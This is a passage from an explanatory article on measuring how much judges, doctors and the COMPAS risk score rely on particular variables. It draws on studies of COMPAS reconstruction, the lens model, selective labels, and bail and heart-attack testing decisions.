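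According to equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias*, race is not an input to COMPAS. If so, changing the race recorded in a defendant's file would not change the score, and reliance on race in the strict sense is zero. COMPAS could still use proxies for race, which would make the average score vary with race among defendants who match on the recorded variables.

### The range for COMPAS

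Fisher and colleagues studied the violent score of 3,373 African-American and white defendants in Broward County. They used 500 defendants to choose a flexible class of kernel models, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. They scrambled race and sex together, and then scrambled age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony together.

| Variables scrambled | Reference model (r/b) | Range across good models | 95% interval |
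|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex therefore raised a good model's error by between 0% and 56%, compared with 77% to 261% for the other group. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score and matter less than the other three variables. The two ranges don't overlap, but the 95% intervals do, so the comparison between the groups is less certain than the ranges alone suggest.

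The upper figure of 3.61 may be too low. Fisher and colleagues limited how sharply the models' predictions could change, so no model in the class, accurate or not, can exceed 3.61. COMPAS might rely on age and criminal history more than that.

For race and sex, the main uncertainty is what the range covers. Fisher and colleagues assume that some good model relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on their unrecorded proxies. But scrambling race removes only the part of a proxy's effect that race can predict. Suppose COMPAS gives a weight of 1 to a standardized answer about employment that has a correlation of 0.3 with race and is unrelated to the recorded variables. Scrambling the answers would raise the squared error by 2, while scrambling race in a surrogate model would raise it by only 2 × 0.3², or 0.18. The range can therefore bound how closely scores follow race, but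 COMPAS could still rely heavily on questions that are loosely related to race.

### Reconstructing the age term

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula. The developer's guide for practitioners gives the violent score as a weighted sum of five items: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and vocation and education. Only the two age items lower the score.

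A defendant with no earlier arrests and the lowest possible value on the other three items should therefore have the lowest score for that age. If the guide's formula is right, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line. In the Broward data they form a curve. Rudin and colleagues estimated how much each extra year lowers the violent raw score:

| Age | Fall in raw score per year |
|---|---|
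| Up to 21.8 | 0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.6 | 0.070 |
| 34.6 to 48.4 | 0.040 |
| Over 48.4 | 0.025 |

Because this method uses the lowest scores instead of averages, it can work even if age is correlated with unrecorded answers. It requires that the items' contributions add together, and that the data include a defendant with the lowest value on every other item at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check this only partly, because the public data contain 11 of the 26 questions behind the violent score and four of the 26 behind the general one. The method also depends on COMPAS being a fixed formula. A judge's most lenient decisions at each age would partly reflect chance.

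The shape of the age curve affects how important race appears, because African-American defendants in Broward County tended to be younger. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica's regression wrongly treated the effect of age as linear, which could make race look important when it isn't. The published regression actually sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), but bands can cause the same problem. On the reconstructed curve, the violent score falls by about 1.1 raw points between the ages of 25 and 45. If the African-American defendants in that band were younger than the white ones, some of the effect of age would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

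Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. The table shows the typical prediction error (root mean square) in raw points:

| Model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent score, without race | Violent score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
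| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

Because race barely improved the predictions, Rudin and colleagues hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are held fixed.

A small gain in accuracy can still come with a noticeable racial gap in scores. Adding race to the random forest for the general score cut the squared error by 0.0095. If the forests with and without race both predicted as well as possible, and race were a yes/no variable, 0.0095 would be the average of the product of the squared racial gap and the variance of race among matching defendants. That variance is at most 0.25, so the typical gap would be at least 0.195 raw points. By Rudin and colleagues' estimate, a defendant under 33 would have to be about three and a half years older for the general score to fall that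 much.

### What a good model with or without race can show

Suppose the bank used savings alone. A surrogate that gave income a weight of 0.3 and savings a weight of 0.7 would have an error only 2% above the minimum. Its reliance on income would be 0.16, although the bank's would be zero. Similarly, an accurate model of COMPAS that uses race doesn't show that COMPAS uses race or any proxy for it beyond age and criminal history. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in Broward County, so a model can use race to correct for its own mistakes in handling those variables.

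A surrogate can also predict decisions well without using a variable that the decision-maker uses. When the bank gives income and savings equal weight, a surrogate that leaves out income is only 5% less accurate than the best one. Rudin and colleagues found that for each of their models with race, a model without it was almost as accurate. The records are therefore compatible with COMPAS not depending on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history, but they don't rule out such a dependence, because the recorded variables could be proxies for race or for unrecorded answers related to it.

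Fisher and colleagues' upper limit of 1.56 is more informative because it applies to every good model in the class. But using it as a limit on COMPAS requires accepting their assumption about unrecorded proxies.

### The developer's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer the reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

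Jackson and Mendoza objected that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" in the guide for the full technical formula, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the developer transforms variables. They dispute the charge that the documentation is wrong, but their second point supports the curved age term, since transforming age would produce one.

They also found a flaw in a test of whether the age curve was complete. Rudin and colleagues had predicted the remaining score with and without age, found little difference, and concluded that nothing further depended on age. But both sets of models included age at first arrest, which can stand in for age, much as savings stood in for income. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had found no sign that COMPAS depended on age at first arrest alone. That doesn't fix the test, because it would still need to leave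 out both variables.

The reply undermines the reconstruction most on criminal history. Rudin and colleagues had counted criminal charges and found that the scores depended surprisingly little on criminal history, but Jackson and Mendoza said that COMPAS counts arrests. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the lowest scores followed criminal history somewhat more clearly. Their comparisons with and without race had also counted charges, so race may have made up for some of that measure's errors.

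The two sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. Rudin and colleagues had described COMPAS as based on 137 variables, but accepted in 2020 that the violent score uses no more than 26. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a statement about a different study, put the number at six. The figures seem to be counts of different things. The 26 are individual questions, which the developer combines into scales before calculating the score. The guide's formula for the violent score has five inputs.

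These analyses may not describe the versions of COMPAS now in use. equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* describes many updates to the original 1996 assessment, and a newer version called the COMPAS-R Core.

### Ranges that allow for unrecorded variables

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to records that omit an important variable. Suppose a loan officer applies one rule to applicants with a local accent and another to everyone else, and the files don't record accents. Each rule is a possible model using the recorded variables. Neither fits all the decisions, but if both fit reasonably well, a large enough Rashomon set will contain both.

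The officer's overall reliance on postal code is the average of the reliance within the two groups, weighted by group size. If the groups had the same mix of applicants, this average would have to lie between the lowest and highest values in the enlarged set. Because the mixes may differ, Donnelly and colleagues widen the range further, and again for sampling error.

The investigator has to supply two numbers that the records can't provide. One is the largest error any of the hidden rules would make if applied to every case. The other is how much a rule's measured reliance could change between the hidden groups.

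Donnelly and colleagues tested the method by planting a hidden variable in four real data sets, including one of 6,907 people scored by COMPAS. They replaced the outcomes with the outputs of two decision trees and hid which tree had produced each one. The ranges contained the true reliance in more than 80% of trials, as intended. Ranges computed without all of the adjustments often missed it. However, the researchers gave the method the correct values of the two numbers, which a real investigator would have to guess.

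Donnelly and colleagues also studied whether lenders need a costly credit score called the External Risk Estimate to predict repayment. This is a question about predictive importance, because the target is the outcome. Every near-optimal model of the recorded variables used the score, and the best model was wrong 29% of the time. When they allowed for hidden rules with errors of up to 32%, the range included models that ignored the score. They conclude that other information, such as income, could easily replace it. The calculation supports only the claim that the data can't rule this out, since nobody has yet shown that a suitable replacement exists.

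## Judging whether a decision-maker relies on the right variables

Reliance measures how much weight a decision-maker gives a variable. To judge whether that weight is right, we can compare the variable's effect on the decisions with how well it predicts the outcome the decision-maker cares about. Psychologists have made such comparisons since the 1950s.

### Brunswik's lens model

A recruiter can't directly observe whether a candidate will do well in a job, so they have to judge from cues such as test scores and references. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared this to looking through a lens, with the cues between the judge and the outcome. As the Brunswik Society (2025) explains, his lens model treats the environment and the judge symmetrically. Each cue is related to the outcome on one side and to the judgment on the other. Kenneth Hammond and Ray Cooksey later developed the model for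 research on judgment.

Researchers using the model fit two linear regressions to the same cues. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the person's judgments. An equation published in 1964 connects the two regressions to the person's accuracy:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)]

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged each term over 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments:

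| Term | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ (achievement) | Correlation between judgments and outcomes | 0.55 |
| G (matching) | Correlation between the two regressions' predictions | 0.81 |
| Rₑ (predictability) | How well the cues predict the outcome | 0.79 |
| Rₛ (consistency) | How well the cues predict the person's judgments | 0.80 |
| C | Correlation between the two regressions' errors | 0.05 |

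Putting the other averages into the equation gives an achievement of 0.53, close to the actual 0.55. People matched the environment less well when they had more cues. G averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in tasks with three or fewer.

If people had applied their own weights with perfect consistency, their average accuracy would have been G × Rₑ, or 0.64. A regression fitted to a person's judgments would therefore usually have been more accurate than the person. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of tasks, 249 from 86 papers. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* warns that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error, which may have biased their results.

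A positive C suggests that the person knows something useful that the regressions miss, such as a cue the researchers didn't record. C averaged 0.13 when participants had to find or assess the cues themselves, but only 0.03 when researchers supplied them.

A decision-maker can have high matching and still use the wrong variables. Suppose repayment depends only on income, but a bank scores applicants only on savings. If income and savings have a correlation of 0.9, G is also 0.9. We have to compare the variables one by one to find this mistake.

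### Comparing effects on decisions and outcomes

An investigator can judge whether a decision-maker relies on the right variables by fitting one model to the decisions and another to the outcomes, using the same cases and variables. For example, a judge may be supposed to detain defendants according to their risk of missing their court date. Four yes/no variables each apply to half of the defendants and are independent of one another. We assume for now that we know each defendant's risk, including the risk for those the judge detains.

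| Variable | Rise in risk of missing court | Rise in detention rate | Importance for the outcome | Reliance (r − b) | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court before | 20 points | 20 points | 0.020 | 0.020 | In proportion |
| Serious current charge | 10 points | 30 points | 0.005 | 0.045 | Overused |
| No fixed address | 20 points | 10 points | 0.020 | 0.005 | Underused |
| Untidy clothes | 0 points | 10 points | 0 | 0.005 | Overused |

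The fourth column shows the result of scrambling each variable in the outcome model, and the fifth shows the same for the decision model. Each value in these columns is half the squared effect, because each variable divides the defendants evenly.

What counts as "in proportion" depends on how strongly the judge responds to risk in general. A regression of this judge's decisions on predicted risk has a slope of 1, so detention rises by one point for each point of risk. If the slope were 2, a variable that raised risk by 20 points should raise detention by 40 points. Because the scale comes from the judge's own decisions, this comparison can't show that the judge is too strict overall.

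The investigator should compare the effects as well as the two importance figures, because squaring removes the direction of the effects. If the judge detained people without a fixed address 20 points *less* often, reliance would be 0.020, the same as the variable's importance for the outcome, even though the judge would be using the address in the wrong direction.

Correlated variables are again best compared as a group, since the two models may divide the credit between them differently.

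### Outcomes that nobody observes

The main obstacle is that we see whether defendants miss court only if the judge releases them, and a test result only if a doctor orders the test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the decision system that the evaluation is meant to improve.

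Suppose 10% of defendants with minor charges would miss court if released. Half of the defendants with serious charges have family at the hearing, and 10% of them would miss court, compared with 30% of the other half. The judge can see whether a defendant's family came, but the records don't include this. The judge releases everyone except the group with the 30% rate.

Serious charges double the average risk of missing court, from 10% to 20%, but the judge detained exactly the riskiest defendants. So in the records, 10% of released defendants miss court whether their charges are minor or serious. Because the charge seems unrelated to risk yet raises the detention rate by 50 points, the investigator would classify it as badly overused.

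*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, distinguishes this useful private information from noise, such as the effects of fatigue. Both make a judge's decisions differ from a model's predictions, but only noise makes the decisions worse. The studies below each needed a way to tell the two apart.

### Doctors testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital. The decision was whether to test for a blocked heart artery, which doctors did in 2.9% of visits. The outcome was whether the test led to treatment, which it did for 14.6% of tested patients. Their model predicted this outcome from 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived.

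Doctors gave too much weight to chest pain. Among patients with the same predicted risk, they tested those with chest pain 16 percentage points more often. They also overtested patients with shortness of breath and undertested those with abdominal pain.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer then built risk scores that each used one type of information, and checked which scores predicted testing after accounting for full predicted risk. Doctors tested patients in the top quarter for symptom-based risk 5.3 percentage points more often than their full predicted risk justified. For risk based on demographics, the excess was 0.8 percentage points. Doctors underused earlier laboratory results and vital signs, since they tested patients with high risk on these measures less often than full predicted risk justified.

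The excess weight doctors gave to symptoms came mainly from nine symptoms that are more common in patients with a blockage than in others. This fits a psychological theory that people give too much weight to stereotypical signs. Doctors also seemed to use too few variables. A risk model with 49 variables best predicted whom they tested, but a model with 224 best predicted the test results.

Showing that doctors overtest requires only the results of the tests they ordered. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

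Undertesting is harder to show because untested patients have no test results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead followed these patients for 30 days. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died, well above the 2% clinical threshold for considering a test.

Doctors may have recognized the danger but thought those patients too frail for treatment. To check, the researchers looked at high-risk untested patients who had not had an electrocardiogram, a cheap test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In this group, 4.3% still had a serious heart problem or died.

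The researchers also compared hospital shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer. High-risk patients who arrived on the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the shifts with the least. Across all patients, more testing made no detectable difference to the risk of death.

Together, these results are strong evidence that doctors tested many of the wrong patients. The evidence about particular symptoms shows only which symptoms predict testing. Symptoms were not randomized, so a patient with chest pain may also be pale or sweating, which a doctor would notice but which is missing from the model's data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this part of their evidence suggestive.

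### Defendants' faces

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a model to predict from a mug shot alone whether a judge would detain the defendant before trial. The face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation they could predict with all their data, which was only about 11% of the total variation in decisions.

Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions of detention 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between defendants with violent and non-violent charges was only 4.8 percentage points. This comparison favours the face, because it compares a score designed to predict detention with a single yes/no variable, whether the charge was violent.

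To find out what the model had picked up, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered images of faces to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention and asked people to describe the differences. This revealed two new features, grooming and heaviness of face. Judges detained the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter, and the quarter with the thinnest faces 7 percentage points more often than the quarter with the heaviest.

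The face also predicted re-arrest, so judges might have been using it as a sign of risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this by comparing three slopes, which here describe a 10-point increase:

- When the face-based prediction rose by 10 points, judges detained about 7 points more defendants.
- For the same rise, re-arrests among released defendants increased by about 6 points.
- When predicted re-arrest risk rose by 10 points, judges detained about 6 points more defendants.

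If judges had responded to the face only as a sign of risk, detention would have risen by just under 4 points, given the 6-point rise in re-arrests. It rose by 7, so by this measure they overused the face or something related to it.

This calculation covers only released defendants. Risk could explain the whole effect only if the link between face and re-arrest were nearly five times as strong among detained defendants as among released ones. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider that implausible and tentatively conclude that judges were making errors. Re-arrest is also an imperfect outcome measure, since police may react to faces too.

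Faces predict detention in the court data, but this doesn't establish that judges use them, because a defendant's grooming might be correlated with behaviour in court that the records omit. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore ran an experiment in which participants played the judge and saw criminal records with randomly altered mug shots. Participants detained people more often when the altered face was less well-groomed or less heavy. This shows that the participants relied on the face, and makes it more plausible that judges do too.

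### Bail decisions in New York City

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with a model's predictions of which defendants would miss court. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. In simulations that counted missed court dates as crime, detaining people by predicted risk reduced crime by up to 24.7% without more detentions, or reduced detentions by up to 41.9% without more crime.

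Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the current charge was part of the problem. Judges tended to be too harsh on low-risk defendants with serious charges and too lenient on high-risk defendants with minor ones, much like the judge in the table above.

These simulations had to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues checked their results with a method that avoids this assumption. It relies on the fact that judges in the same court receive similar cases, but some release many more defendants than others:

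1. Take the defendants released by the most lenient judges, whose behaviour after release is known.
2. Use the model to choose the riskiest of them for detention, until the detention rate equals that of a stricter group of judges.
3. Compare the crime that remains with the crime among defendants whom the stricter judges released.

The model achieved the same reduction in crime as the stricter judges with about half as many extra detentions. But the method can only add detentions, so it can't test the release of people whom even lenient judges detained.

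Another possible explanation is that judges were pursuing a different goal. State law required them to consider only the risk of missing court, but a judge who also worried about violence might deliberately give more weight to a serious charge. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether any reasonable set of preferences and private information could explain the decisions, and found that none could for at least 20% of New York judges. Those judges must therefore have been making systematic errors about risk.

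Private information doesn't seem to help most judges much. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, and found that 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm when they did.

As with the doctors, the evidence for the errors is stronger than the evidence for their causes. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that judges ranked defendants badly by risk. The charge helps predict those errors, but nobody changed the charge on a file to see whether the decision changed. Judges may instead be responding to prosecutors, who may argue harder for detention in serious cases.

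### Whether using a variable helps

Vebman's consequence-weighted loss combines reliance and outcomes in one number. Let s be the chance that a defendant would miss court if released. Detaining someone who would have appeared has a loss of 1, and releasing someone who misses court has a loss of λ. The expected loss is therefore 1 − s for detention and λs for release, so detention is better when s is above 1/(1 + λ).

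Vebman compares the cost of the judge's decisions with the cost of the decisions predicted after scrambling X. With f as the judge's average decision, the measure simplifies to

r = E{ [f(X,W) − f(X′,W)] × [(1 + λ)s − 1] }

The first bracket is how much more often the judge detains this defendant because of the real value of X. The second is the benefit of detaining them, which is negative if release would be better. As before, r is positive if using X helps and negative if it does harm. There is no baseline to subtract, because the measure is zero when X keeps its real values.

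For the independent variables in the earlier table, r is (1 + λ) × the rise in risk × the rise in detention × Var(X). With λ = 1, the serious charge scores 2 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.015, and untidy clothes score zero. The charge's score is positive even though the judge overuses it, because an exaggerated response to a useful variable can still be better than a random one. The sign of r therefore can't replace the comparison of effects.

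The sign can depend on λ, which is a value judgment. Suppose a judge detains only defendants who have both a serious charge and an earlier missed court date. Of the defendants, 40% have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only the charge and 10% have only the missed date. The chance of missing court is 40% for those with both and 30% for those with only the missed date. Scrambling the charge would cut the detention rate from 40% to 25%.

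- With λ = 1, detention is worthwhile only above a risk of 50%, so every detention is a mistake. Using the charge leads to more of them, and r is −0.02.
- With λ = 2, detention is worthwhile above 33%, so the judge is right to detain the defendants with both. Now r is +0.045.

Changing λ can reverse the sign only if scrambling changes the overall detention rate, but changing the outcome can reverse it even when the rate stays the same. For example, if people without a fixed address missed court more often but committed fewer violent crimes than others, detaining them more often at the same overall rate would reduce missed court dates but increase violent crime.

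The measure also requires the risk s for every defendant, including those the judge detained, so it doesn't avoid the problem of unobserved outcomes. Vebman's example treats these risks as known.

### Useful variables that a decision-maker should not use

A variable can reduce mistakes and still be an unlawful or unfair basis for a decision. If defendants of one race missed court more often, using race could give a positive r. The judge would still be treating people differently because of their race, and would fail conditional statistical parity.

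Leaving out a variable can be unfair too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that the risk scores courts use do not include race or sex, but they cite evidence that scoring women the same way as men can overestimate women's risk of reoffending. A court then has to choose between applying the same formula to everyone and making equally accurate predictions for both sexes.

Even a permitted variable can widen gaps between groups. Younger defendants are more likely to reoffend, and Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants. A judge who relies on age exactly as much as it predicts risk will therefore detain Black defendants more often, other things being equal.

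In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated how much of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City was due to differences in risk. They used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct for each race, including defendants whom judges had detained. They attribute two-thirds of the gap to the unequal effect of the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. Their measure includes this effect regardless of its source, so it doesn't show how much came from using race itself.

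The outcome may also be biased. If police arrest people from some neighbourhoods more readily for the same behaviour, living there will predict re-arrest. A judge who weights neighbourhood exactly in proportion to re-arrest risk would then repeat the bias of the police.

Some variables are unsuitable because people can fake them. Vebman suggests that a university might want its admissions officers to rely less on self-reported hours of community service than on exam scores, to prevent manipulation. The hours might predict success well until applicants learned that officers considered them.

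Vebman also proposes a comparison that can account for such concerns. The investigator writes down an ideal decision rule, measures how much that rule relies on each variable, and compares the resulting ranking of variables with the real decision-maker's. This doesn't require outcome data, so it works even when outcomes are missing. But a mismatch shows only that the decision-maker departs from the investigator's ideal, and the investigator still has to defend that ideal.
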